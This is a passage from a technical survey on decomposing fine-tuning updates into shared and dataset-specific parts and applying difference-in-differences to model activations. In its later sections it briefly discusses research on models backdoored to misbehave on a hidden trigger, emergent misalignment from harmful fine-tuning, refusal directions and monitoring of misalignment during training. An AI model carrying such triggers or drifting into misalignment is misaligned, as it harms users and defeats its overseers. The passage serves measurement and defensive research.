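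The angle-based version of JIVE, known as AJIVE, is similar to DeVec but avoids its problems with rank and order. Feng and colleagues begin by discarding weak directions, because noise gives a data matrix full rank even when the underlying signal has low rank. This involves a trade-off. A strict cut-off gives accurate estimates of the directions it keeps but may lose part of the shared signal, and a loose one lets in noise. AJIVE then combines the remaining directions in a way that is equivalent to averaging the projectors,

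(P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average as the shared directions. The order of the updates makes no difference. The average also gives partial credit, since a direction that three of eight updates use, and that is perpendicular to everything else, has an eigenvalue of 3/8. In DeVec's product of all eight projectors it would have an eigenvalue of 0.

With noisy data, the output spaces usually have no direction exactly in common. *Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* describes two alternatives. One is to find a single compromise direction that lies between the spaces, and the other is to find a separate direction in each space and make these as similar as possible. AJIVE finds a compromise. If each space is a single direction and the two are 20° apart, AJIVE returns the direction halfway between them, whereas DeVec returns that of the first update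 in the product.

Deciding whether directions are close enough to count as shared still requires a threshold, which should depend on the noise. *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (Feng, Hannig and Marron, 2015), an earlier version of AJIVE, uses a theorem that limits how far noise can turn a subspace, and counts directions as shared if noise could explain the angle between them. For fine-tunes, one could estimate how far noise turns the subspace from repeated runs with different seeds. A fixed threshold of 0.85 may be far too strict. The output overlap of 0.18 to 0.19 between Du and colleagues' rank-8 adapters means the eight squared cosines sum to about 1.5, so at most one of them could exceed 0.85. DeVec would assign most of each update to its specific component, although the adapters had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

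### When more fine-tunes help

Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, prove that a larger pool of fine-tunes gives a better estimate of what they share, up to a point. They measure how different the individual parts are with a number θ, defined as 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the average of the projectors onto the individual subspaces. θ is 0 if all the updates have an individual direction in common, and 1 − 1/K if the individual subspaces of all K updates are perpendicular to each other.

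Let x be the size of the noise relative to the weakest direction in the signal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming only a few shared directions, the error in the estimated shared subspace is at most about

x√(1/K + 1/(nKθ)) + x²/θ

where n is the number of output dimensions and Kθ is at least 1. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many fine-tunes halve it. Yang and Ma also prove that no method can improve on this rate when the noise is low. The second term doesn't shrink at all. It comes from the first step of AJIVE, because noise biases the directions estimated from each matrix, and averaging does not remove a bias that all the estimates have in common.

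Both terms grow as θ falls. Suppose seven of eight chat fine-tunes learn to apologise a lot, each from its own dataset. This reduces θ to at most 1/8 and makes the directions that all eight share harder to estimate. If all eight learn to apologise, θ is 0, and no algorithm can determine from the updates whether the datasets happened to teach the same habit or fine-tuning itself causes it. Only a control run on data without apologies can distinguish the two. Yang and Ma show that, for two updates, no estimator can detect whether any direction is shared if θ is much smaller than the noise.

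Li and Lyu (2026), in *Spectral Joint Subspace Estimation for Heterogeneous Multi-View Data*, find that the lasting error depends on how V_k and W_k are related. For weight updates, this is the relation between the inputs that trigger the shared changes and those that trigger the individual changes. If its sign varies randomly from one update to the next, the errors cancel and the estimate keeps improving with K. If the sign is the same in most updates, they prove for a simple case that the bias can remain. Fine-tunes of one model might well fall into this second case, since they all receive similar activations.

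They also propose giving less weight to noisier matrices. In one simulation, the cleaner of two matrices received a weight of 0.99995 and the noisier one 0.00005. This gave a better estimate than either equal weights or the cleaner matrix alone. A single matrix isn't enough to identify which of its directions are shared, so even a very noisy second one is useful.

### What Iso-CTS and CUSD count as common

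Two methods for merging models also divide updates into common and specific parts, but define "common" differently. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iso-CTS, which adds all the updates together and takes the leading singular directions of the sum as the common subspace. It then removes the common output directions from each update and takes the leading directions of what remains as task-specific. To build the merged model, it makes all these directions perpendicular and gives them equal strength. By default, 80% of the directions are common, which leaves about seven specific directions for each task in a layer with 768 dimensions and a pool of 20 tasks.

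A direction therefore counts as common in Iso-CTS if it is large in the sum of the updates. A single very large update can make its own direction large in the sum, and two opposing updates can cancel out. In a related experiment, Marczak and colleagues kept only the leading directions of the sum and gradually increased their number. The first few rapidly improved accuracy on several tasks, notably digit recognition and satellite image classification. These directions were evidently common to groups of similar tasks, not to all the tasks.

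In *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, Wang, Zou and Li (2026) use common–unique subspace decomposition (CUSD) to classify input directions as common or unique. They compute one set of perpendicular input directions for all the updates. For each direction v, they measure how strongly each update responds to it, ‖ΔWᵢv‖, and calculate the standard deviation of these values across the updates. For language models that generate text, they first divide the values by their mean. Directions with a low standard deviation are common, and those with a high one are unique. CUSD places the boundary at a dip in the distribution of the standard deviations. If there is no dip, it classifies every direction as common.

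A common direction in CUSD need not involve a common change, because updates can respond equally strongly to an input but map it to completely different outputs. An input direction that no update acts on also counts as common. Wang and colleagues state that "unique" is only an operational label for directions that a few tasks dominate, and does not imply that other tasks lack the feature.

A small case, adapted from Yang and Ma, illustrates how much these definitions differ. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular unit vectors, let t be their sum, and consider two updates without noise:

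A₁ = e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.3(e₂ − e₃)tᵀ

A₂ = e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.3(e₂ + e₃)tᵀ

Both write e₁ in response to the same input, and each also writes to its own direction. These two directions are perpendicular.

| Method | What makes a direction common | Common part in this case |
|---|---|---|
| DeVec | It lies in or near every update's output space | e₁ |
| AJIVE | It is close to the output spaces on average | e₁ |
| Iso-CTS, one common direction | It is large in the sum of the updates | A direction 20° away from e₁ |
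| CUSD | All updates respond to it about equally strongly | Everything |

Iso-CTS gives a tilted direction because the e₃ terms cancel in the sum, while the e₂ terms add and mix with e₁. Stacking the two matrices side by side and taking their leading output direction gives the same tilt. Kaushik and colleagues used a similar procedure to look for a universal subspace, so their leading directions may also mix shared and individual parts. CUSD puts everything in the common part because the two updates respond with equal strength to every input. Any of these definitions might be useful for merging, but only the first two recover the direction that both updates write to in the same way.

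### Contrastive PCA and its free parameter

The methods so far need a pool of fine-tunes. Contrastive PCA compares one treated case with one control. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, instead look for directions that vary a lot in a target dataset and little in a background dataset. They choose the unit vector v that maximises

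vᵀC_Xv − α vᵀC_Yv

where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the target and the background. For weight updates, one could replace them with ΔWΔWᵀ for the treated and control runs. Unlike DeVec, this takes account of how strong each direction is.

The result depends on α, which sets the penalty for variation in the background. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target. As α approaches infinity, it considers only directions in which the background doesn't vary at all. Suppose there are three candidates:

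| Direction | Variance in target | Variance in background | Chosen when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 8 | Below 0.93 |
| b | 3 | 0.5 | Between 0.93 and 5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0 | Above 5 |

Direction a has the largest difference in variance until α is nearly 1, although most of its variation also occurs in the background. Direction c is absent from the background, but it is so weak that it might be noise. An analyst looking for what the target dataset contributes would probably want b, but the data don't determine the right α. Abid and colleagues compute results for 40 values of α, group similar ones, and show the user one from each group. This is reasonable for exploring data, but it doesn't produce a single dataset-specific component.

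The choice of background dataset seems to matter less than one might expect. In one experiment, the target images were handwritten digits on top of pictures of grass, and ordinary PCA mostly found variation in the grass. Contrastive PCA separated the zeros from the ones when the background dataset contained other grass pictures, and pictures of bicycles or sky worked about as well. A rough control can evidently reveal a strong pattern, though it may not be enough to measure the pattern's size.

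*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) removes the free parameter by finding the direction with the most variance in the target, subject to a variance of at most 1 in the background. The method can also handle several backgrounds, each with its own limit, which would suit a set of different control runs. But the limit of 1 makes sense only because the method first scales every feature to unit variance. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, and rotating them before scaling would generally give a different answer, so the scaling replaces the free parameter with another arbitrary choice.

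### Removing toxicity with the specific component

For DeVec's best-known result, Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two collections of toxic text, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They removed from each toxic update the part it shared with a pool of other fine-tunes, then subtracted the remainder from the original model. The control tasks were maths problems, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages. Lower toxicity scores are better.

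| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Minus the whole toxic update | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Minus the specific component | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The specific component has two averages, one for each of the two toxic fine-tunes. Model Surgery is an earlier editing method that uses classifiers trained on the model's activations to find which weights to change.

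Subtracting the specific component reduced toxicity more than subtracting the whole update did, and it harmed performance on the control tasks less. A difference in subtraction strength alone probably can't explain both results, because subtracting less of the whole update should preserve performance on the control tasks but leave more toxicity, and subtracting more should do the opposite. The specific component therefore appears to be a better direction for this edit.

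It is less clear that the specific component works better because it isolates toxicity. Directions that many fine-tunes use may be important for general abilities, so leaving them alone could protect performance on the control tasks regardless of what the model learned from the toxic data. A useful control would remove an equal number of randomly chosen output directions from the toxic update before subtracting it, and another would remove the directions with the largest singular values, but Damirchi and colleagues report neither.

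Some models in the pool may also share changes with the toxic fine-tune, although the paper describes them all as unrelated to toxic text. The pool includes models trained on physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, but also two "uncensored" chat models, which may have learned some of the same willingness to produce offensive text. DeVec would remove anything they share with the toxic update from that update's specific component. The same could happen with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained to avoid toxic text. If this training used the same output directions as the toxic fine-tune but with the opposite sign, DeVec would count them as shared. It is also not entirely clear which models the pool contained, since the main text mentions seven other fine-tunes and the appendix lists ten.

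Damirchi and colleagues tested several pools and found the best balance between low toxicity and general ability with the largest. Performance on the control tasks fell most when the pool contained only two chat models. They conclude that a larger pool isolates toxicity better, which may be right. But each added fine-tune can only remove more of the toxic update, so the specific component gets shorter. Subtracting the same multiple of a shorter vector should do less damage even if it isolates toxicity no better. Comparing pools at equal toxicity or with specific components of equal length would be more informative.

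The threshold matters as well. When it was too high, accuracy on maths problems fell sharply as they subtracted larger multiples of the specific component, apparently because that component included shared directions. With a threshold of 0.80, accuracy stayed stable but more toxicity remained. For two updates, the difference between 0.80 and 0.85 is less than 4°. They chose 0.85 because it gave a good balance in their experiments. This is a sensible way to tune an editing method, but it means that the good result is not independent evidence that 0.85 is the true boundary between shared and specific directions.

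### Why better merging is weak evidence

DeVec also improves merging. With eight image tasks and a small CLIP model, it raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.0% to 73.6%. It also raised the accuracy of AdaMerging, which learns how much of each update to add, from 70.1% to 75.1% with one coefficient per update and from 80.1% to 82.5% with separate coefficients for each layer.

DeVec adds the shared component of every pair of updates as an extra vector with its own coefficient. Eight updates form 28 pairs, so the merging method has many more coefficients to adjust. Some of the improvement could come from this flexibility rather than from a correct split. Adding 28 random combinations of the original updates instead would test this.

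Another experiment suggests that the specific components also contain information useful for other tasks. For each of ten image tasks, Damirchi and colleagues combined the updates from the other nine to do that task, learning the coefficients from its training data. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten tasks.

| Vectors combined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.7% |
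| Whole updates | 58.3% |
| Shared components only | 61.5% |
| Specific components only | 55.3% |

The shared components transferred best, although there were again more of them. But the specific components also raised accuracy by 8.6 points on supposedly unrelated tasks. They should have helped little there if each contained only changes specific to its own dataset.

The reason may be that a component is specific only relative to the pool of datasets used in the split. In another test, Damirchi and colleagues split the update for house numbers using the update for traffic signs. The specific component of the house-number update still improved recognition of handwritten digits about as much as the whole update did. So it contained knowledge of digits, which would have counted as shared if the pool had also included handwritten digits.

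For both Iso-CTS and CUSD, good accuracy is weak evidence of where the true boundary between common and task-specific directions is. When Marczak and colleagues used Iso-CTS to merge models for 20 tasks, adding task-specific directions increased accuracy by up to 2.8 points. But accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its best value whether the common subspace took up 50% or 90% of the directions.

CUSD improved 42 of 44 combinations of models and merging methods, which is impressive for a technique that needs no data. Wang and colleagues also included the kind of control that the DeVec experiments lack. They replaced the unique directions with an equal number of random ones, or with those that had the most energy (the largest responses across updates). These are average accuracies for two CLIP models merged by task arithmetic:

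| Directions treated as unique | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Random | 59.2% | 65.6% |
| Most energy | 73.8% | 81.1% |
| Chosen by CUSD | 76.5% | 81.7% |

Choosing random directions made the merged models worse, so the choice matters. But choosing the directions with the most energy gave 77% of CUSD's improvement on the first model and 94% on the second. Most of the benefit seems to come from restraining a few very large directions, whether or not they are specific to one task.

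For CLIP and RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues found that discarding the unique parts entirely was a good default. The merged models then usually performed better overall, even though the discarded parts were supposed to be the most characteristic of each task. Performance on individual tasks can still fall sharply. With one merging method on the smaller RoBERTa model, the average score rose from 42.3 to 57.4, but the score for recognising duplicate questions fell from 76.4 to 36.6. Part of what CUSD discarded was presumably important for that task.

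A more direct test uses updates whose shared directions are known in advance. Damirchi and colleagues generated pairs of artificial matrices with 100 shared directions, and DeVec recovered all of them when there was no noise. With moderate noise, the average angle between the true and recovered directions stayed below 30°. An error of 30° is large for a method that treats directions more than 23° apart as different, though Damirchi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of robustness.

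## Difference-in-differences on activations

Weight updates can be a poor guide to what a dataset taught, because two runs on the same data can change very different weights and still have nearly the same effect. Activations avoid much of this problem. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) made 15 fine-tunes of each of three base models, three for each of five domains, such as law and medicine. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the models grouped by domain. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The average score was 0.61 for activation updates and −0.04 for LoRA weights. Part of this gap may come from comparing the LoRA matrices themselves instead of their product, but it is consistent with the finding that repeated runs agree far better in their activations than in their weights.

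### The estimator

Let h₀(x), h_T(x) and h_C(x) be the activations of the base, treated and control models on the same text x, at the same layer and token position. The difference-in-differences is

D(x) = [h_T(x) − h₀(x)] − [h_C(x) − h₀(x)]

The method comes from fields such as economics and health research, where researchers use it to compare the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The two groups often differ from the start, and subtracting each group's starting value removes that difference.

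Two fine-tunes of the same model have no such difference to remove. The base activations cancel, which leaves

D(x) = h_T(x) − h_C(x)

Suppose the base model's activation on some text is (1, 1, 1), the treated run shifts it by (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), and the control run shifts it by (0.5, 0, 0.2). Subtracting the control shift from the treated shift leaves (0, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the control model's activation, (1.5, 1, 1.2), from the treated model's, (1.5, 1.8, 1.2), gives the same result.

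The base model is still worth running for the control-minus-base change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 62.3% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The difference-in-differences is −16.3 points with or without the first figure. But the first figure also shows that the harmful fine-tune lost 24.8 points in total, and that harmless fine-tuning could account for 8.5 of them. (The 8.5 points are within the noise of that small test.)

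Few published studies apply the full estimator to activations. Most compare each fine-tuned model only with its base. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, ranks features by how much fine-tuning raises their average activation, even though it includes fine-tunes on both correct and incorrect advice. Domingues and colleagues calculated the full contrast, but for behaviour rather than activations. The evidence on how well the estimator works for activations is therefore mostly indirect.

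### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences depends on an assumption called parallel trends. For fine-tuning, it means that without the special content, the treated run would have moved as the control did. If h_T⁰(x) is the activation the treated run would have had without that content, then, averaging over seeds,

average of [h_T⁰(x) − h₀(x)] = average of [h_C(x) − h₀(x)]

*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (Rodrigues and Hatfield, 2026) shows that parallel trends holds exactly when any difference between the groups that the treatment did not cause is the same before and after treatment. Two runs from one base model have no difference before treatment, so any difference that the treatment did not cause must also be zero afterwards. Parallel trends therefore requires the control run to be a complete stand-in for the treated run, which is the same requirement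 as in choosing a control run.

Economists often test the parallel-trends assumption by checking whether the groups moved in parallel before the treatment, but two fine-tunes of one model have no earlier period to check. The closest substitute is probably to train a second control on different harmless content and compare the two controls. If they differ by more than seed noise, the choice of control is affecting the result.

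Suppose the control run in the small example had a higher learning rate and moved twice as far, by (1, 0, 0.4). The estimate becomes

(0.5, 0.8, 0.2) − (1, 0, 0.4) = (−0.5, 0.8, −0.2)

The estimate is still correct for the middle coordinate, but it now shows effects on the first and third that don't exist. Someone interpreting it might report that the dataset suppressed whatever those two coordinates represent.

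Adding the estimate to the model as a test might not expose the mistake. The estimate is about 34° away from the correct direction and 1.2 times as long. When Gröger and colleagues trained constant pushes to produce particular behaviours, they could typically rotate a push by up to 34°, or make it 1.34 times as long, and keep at least 90% of its effect. The tolerance fell to 13° when they rotated the push for one trait towards the push for another, so the damage depends on what the false effects represent.

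An obvious repair is to rescale the control's shift before subtracting it. If t and c are the treated and control shifts, the multiple of c that best fits t is

λ = (t·c) / (c·c)

In the example, λ is 0.5, and t − 0.5c gives the correct (0, 0.8, 0). However, fitting λ also removes any real effect that points in the same direction as the control's shift. Suppose the control moves by (0.5, 0, 0.2) and the special content adds (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), so the treated run moves by (1, 0.8, 0.4). Ordinary subtraction recovers the content's effect exactly, but the fitted λ is 2, and t − 2c leaves only (0, 0.8, 0).

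*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activations of four models along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. In LLaMA and Gemma, fine-tuning on ordinary maths and on harmful medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction within this trait space, but by different distances, so rescaling the control would have removed most of the difference between harmful and harmless training.

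The distances are also confounded by learning rate, which Nghiem and colleagues chose separately for each combination of model and dataset. Matching the training recipes is safer than correcting for a mismatch afterwards. Distance alone also failed to identify the harmful runs. Two LLaMA fine-tunes had moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

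Even when the parallel trends assumption holds, D is the effect of the content under one recipe. We can treat D as a component that would have the same effect elsewhere only if activation updates are also additive. Xu and colleagues tested additivity by training models on mixtures of two datasets and comparing their activation updates with those from training on each dataset separately.

| Datasets | Cosine with first alone | Cosine with second alone | Cosine with sum |
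|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and common sense | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Maths and code | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Common sense and code | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The sum is always closest, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. The match may be imperfect partly because the sum includes the shared component twice. If the shared component and the two specific ones were perpendicular and equally long, this double counting would lower the cosine from 1 to 0.94. It would not explain values near 0.7, so updates seem to add up only roughly.

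### When the second difference matters

The base activations cancel only if both runs start from the same model and the analyst compares them on the same texts. Otherwise, subtracting the base activations changes the result.

| Comparison | Estimate | What must be true without the special content |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting models | (h_T − h₀) − (h_C − h₀′) | The recipe would move both starting models equally |
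| Related and unrelated texts | (h_T − h₀) on related texts − (h_T − h₀) on unrelated texts | Fine-tuning would move both kinds of text equally |
| Triple difference | (h_T − h_C) on related texts − (h_T − h_C) on unrelated texts | Any mismatch between the runs would be the same on both kinds of text |

Suppose the treated and control runs start from different checkpoints. The treated run goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 1.8, 1.2), and the control goes from (1.4, 1, 0.7) to (1.9, 1, 0.9). Subtracting the control's final activations from the treated run's gives (−0.4, 0.8, 0.3), which mixes the content's effect with the difference between the starting models. Subtracting the control's shift from the treated run's shift removes that difference and gives (0, 0.8, 0). Comparing shifts this way only makes sense for related checkpoints, such as the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of one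 model, because separately trained models generally use different coordinates.

Parallel trends is much harder to defend here. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions in a chat format, so a chat dataset will probably change it less than it changes the pre-trained version. The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that if it holds for an outcome, it will generally fail for the outcome's logarithm. For example, if a recipe raises a feature from 2 to 3 in one starting model, the parallel change in a model that starts at 4 could be to 5 (adding 1) or to 6 (multiplying by 1.5), and the data on the first model can't show which is right. According to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), the scale stops mattering if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of untreated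 outcomes and not just their average. Well-matched runs from the same base should meet that condition, so they are worth using whenever possible.

An analyst without a control run can compare how much fine-tuning changed the model's activations on text related to the fine-tuning data and on unrelated text. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies this idea to performance, comparing a model's improvement on texts it trained on with its improvement on held-out texts.

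*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to activations. It compares three instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. For each harmful request, it takes the activation update, meaning the change from the pre-trained to the instruction-tuned model, and subtracts the average update on the harmless questions. The table shows how closely the leading direction of the updates matched the refusal direction, which is the instruction-tuned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones.

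| Model | Cosine before subtracting harmless questions | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.50 |

This is less impressive than it looks, because the average of Nakamura's difference-in-differences is

(tuned on harmful − tuned on harmless) − (base on harmful − base on harmless)

The first bracket is the refusal direction, so a high cosine is partly a result of how the calculation is set up. The second bracket is the difference between the two kinds of prompt that was already present in the pre-trained model. The method is meant to remove that difference, so a cosine below 1 isn't necessarily a failure. The lower cosine for Qwen could mean that its pre-trained version already separated harmful requests from harmless questions more strongly.

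Nakamura also tested whether the updates' leading directions cause refusal. Removing the top three from the middle layers reduced refusals from 99% to 0% for Gemma, from 96% to 54% for Qwen and from 97% to 80% for Llama, while removing three random directions had little effect. But Nakamura took these directions from the updates before subtracting the changes on harmless questions, so the experiment doesn't test the direction that the difference-in-differences found.

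The choice of unrelated texts matters as much as the choice of control run. Nakamura's harmful prompts are requests and the harmless ones are factual questions, so the result may include changes in how the model handles requests in general. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a similar problem in models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. These models' activation updates were longer on harmful prompts without the trigger than on average text, and sometimes longer than on harmful prompts with the trigger. Comparing triggered harmful prompts with ordinary conversation would therefore confuse the effect of the trigger with that of harmfulness, so the right comparison is with the same harmful prompts without the trigger.

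The **triple difference** subtracts both the change in a control run and the change on unrelated texts. Suppose the control again moves twice as far as it should, by (1, 0, 0.4) on every text, while the treated run moves by (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) on related texts and (0.5, 0, 0.2) on unrelated ones. The treated-minus-control difference is (−0.5, 0.8, −0.2) on related texts and (−0.5, 0, −0.2) on unrelated texts. Subtracting the second from the first removes the false effects and leaves (0, 0.8, 0).

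A triple difference doesn't require parallel trends in either comparison, as long as both comparisons are wrong by the same amount (*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, 2025). According to *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026), the estimate may remain biased if the sources of error differ. For instance, if a badly matched control moves too far on medical questions but not on history questions, a triple difference between those topics will still contain the error.

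The triple difference also removes any effect of the content that reaches the unrelated texts. If the treated run had shifted activations on those texts by (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), the triple difference would be (0, 0.2, 0), although the content's effect on related texts is still 0.8. This makes it a poor choice for studying emergent misalignment, where the main concern is that harmful training on one topic affects all the others.

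### How much of an update is the same on every text

Comparisons between texts can only detect changes that vary with the text. In November 2026 Gröger and colleagues measured how much of a fine-tune's effect varies with the text. They trained rank-8 LoRAs for 18 language models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, then split the activation updates into their average over inputs and a remainder for each input. On average, an input's update had a cosine of 0.91 with the average update. The squared length of the average update was 83% of the mean squared length of the individual updates.

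To test the effect on behaviour, they applied the same split to what the LoRA adds at each weight matrix. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy, and keeping only the rest preserved 61%. Either part alone can produce most of the gain, so these figures add up to 146% and aren't shares of a total.

The 61% also depends on how the constant part is removed. Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at every position. When they instead estimated separate averages for the last token and the earlier prompt positions, and subtracted each only at its own positions, the LoRA kept 84% of its gain. Removing everything along the constant part's direction left 75%. The constant part is sufficient for most of the improvement on these tasks but doesn't seem to be necessary. For arbitrary rules that the model could only learn from the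 training data, such as a letter cipher, the constant part alone kept 74% of the gain and removing it left 26%, so it was less sufficient but more necessary than on the other tasks.

The cosine of 0.91 is weak evidence that the models learned a constant push, because a LoRA with random weights already had a cosine of 0.84 with its own average. The reason is that the inputs to a weight matrix have a large average of their own. If z(x) is the input, μ is its average and ΔW is the weight update, then

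ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every text. For a random ΔW, its expected share of the output's energy equals μ's share of the energy in z(x), so the output looks constant whenever the input is nearly constant. Comparing the updates with independently trained vectors is more informative. Gröger and colleagues trained a separate model that could only add one fixed vector per layer. The LoRAs' average updates had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with these vectors, compared with 0.06 for random LoRAs.

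None of this shows whether the constant part is specific to a dataset. To find out, one can apply the same split to D(x). The average of D(x) over texts estimates the part that is specific to the treated content and constant across inputs, and the remainder estimates the specific part that varies. Subtracting the values for unrelated texts from those for related texts removes the constant specific part if it affects both kinds of text equally.

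Dataset-specific changes seem to affect activations on unrelated text to varying degrees. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that base and instruction-tuned models had similar activations on web text at all depths, but differed in the later layers on prompts that gave instructions. By contrast, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that activation differences on unrelated text contain information about the fine-tuning domain. Unrelated text would be a reasonable baseline in the first case, but subtracting it in the second would remove part of the dataset-specific effect.

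Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the updates on training prompts with those on evaluation prompts. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and evaluated them on general questions or prompts from a harmfulness test. They then reconstructed the update on each evaluation prompt from the average training update and the 128 directions along which the training updates varied most. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real updates.

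The models therefore changed in similar ways on training prompts and on quite different questions. But some of this agreement could come from the average training update, which is included in every reconstruction. The random LoRAs show that updates can resemble their average without any learning.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the reconstruction worked better for evaluation prompts whose activations before fine-tuning resembled those of the training prompts. They measured resemblance by how much of a prompt's original activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. In layer 32 of 64, with 128 directions, this measure explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with only 3% for random directions. In the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%.

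The random directions control for the choice of directions but not for the choice of dataset. All three experiments used harmful data, so the overlap could be a feature of fine-tuning in general. One could test this by training on harmless answers to the same prompts and repeating the analysis on h_T − h_C. If the overlap stayed high, the dataset-specific part of the change would also have spread from the training prompts to the evaluation prompts.

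### Where to measure, and on what scale

Every model in the comparison has to process exactly the same text, including the formatting. If each model writes its own answer and the analyst compares activations on those answers, the difference includes the effect of reading different words. Chat models usually receive prompts with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, while researchers often give base models the raw text. Nakamura found that with this mismatch, the updates appeared to need two to four times as many directions to capture 95% of their energy. Giving both models the same chat format fixed this. The error would cancel in h_T − h_C if both fine-tunes used the same format, but it would distort every comparison with the base.

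Within a layer, the best place to measure is the residual stream after both the attention block and the MLP have added their outputs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that in one Llama model the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's. Measuring only the MLP would miss changes made by attention and by earlier layers.

Xu and colleagues compared depths and token positions by how well the resulting updates grouped models by domain.

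| Layer (at the last token) | Silhouette score | Token (in the last layer) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the way up | 0.51 | First | 0.22 |
| Halfway | 0.61 | Middle | 0.39 |
| Two thirds of the way up | 0.64 | Last | 0.61 |
| Last | 0.61 | Weighted average of all | 0.64 |

The middle and later layers seem a sensible default, and Zhang and colleagues also found more overlap in the middle layer than in the last. But Xu and colleagues used only one dataset per domain, so their best layer may have come out best partly because a dataset's format is easiest to detect there. As with subspace overlap, analysts should choose the layer in advance, because picking the one with the largest difference afterwards will tend to overstate the effect.

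Results from Gröger and colleagues also support using the last token of the prompt. When they switched their LoRAs on only while the model read the prompt, the LoRAs kept 83% of their gain across six tasks and behaviours, compared with 12% when switched on only while the model wrote its answer. A few cases went the other way, such as imitating a pirate in two models without instruction tuning, so activations during the answer are worth checking too. *Watch the Weights* avoids averaging over all tokens because a few positions have extremely large activations that can dominate the average.

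Dividing each activation by its own length can also change the result. If the treated activation is (6, 4) and the control's is (3, 4), the difference is (3, 0). After scaling both to length 1, the difference is about (0.23, −0.25), so the second coordinate appears to have fallen although the content had no effect on it. Dividing all of a model's activations by the same constant avoids this problem. To compare models whose activations differed in size by a factor of about 80, Nghiem and colleagues divided each model's updates by the length of its average activation before fine-tuning.

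### Noise from runs and from texts

An estimate of D varies with both the seeds and the sample of texts. With m treated runs, m control runs and n texts, the variance of the estimate along any one direction is roughly

2σ²_run / m + σ²_text / n

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of a run's average update across seeds, and σ_text is the standard deviation of D(x) across texts. Suppose σ_run is 0.1 and σ_text is 0.5. With one run per condition and 100 texts, the standard error is 0.15. Increasing the number of texts to 10,000 only reduces it to 0.14, whereas using five runs per condition with 100 texts reduces it to 0.08.

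Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that the number of runs usually limits precision more than the number of prompts. An average update estimated from 10 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with one estimated from 200. When they measured how much the traits weakened with only the constant part left in place, the 95% interval was 0.024 wide if they resampled runs and 0.007 wide if they resampled only the prompts within each run.

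In thousands of dimensions, small errors also add up to a long vector. If the true effect has length 0.8 and each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise alone has a length of about 1.28. The estimate will then have a length of about 1.5 and a cosine of only 0.53 with the true effect. The length of D is therefore poor evidence that the content had any effect, unless we compare it with the difference between two control runs that used different seeds.

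Two independent pairs of treated and control runs give a better estimate of the effect's size. Each pair gives a difference-in-differences, D₁ or D₂, averaged over the same texts. Averaged over seeds, the dot product D₁·D₂ equals the squared length of the true effect, because the seed noise in the two estimates is independent and adds nothing to the dot product on average. In this example, the dot product would average 0.64, whereas the squared length of a single estimate would average about 2.3.

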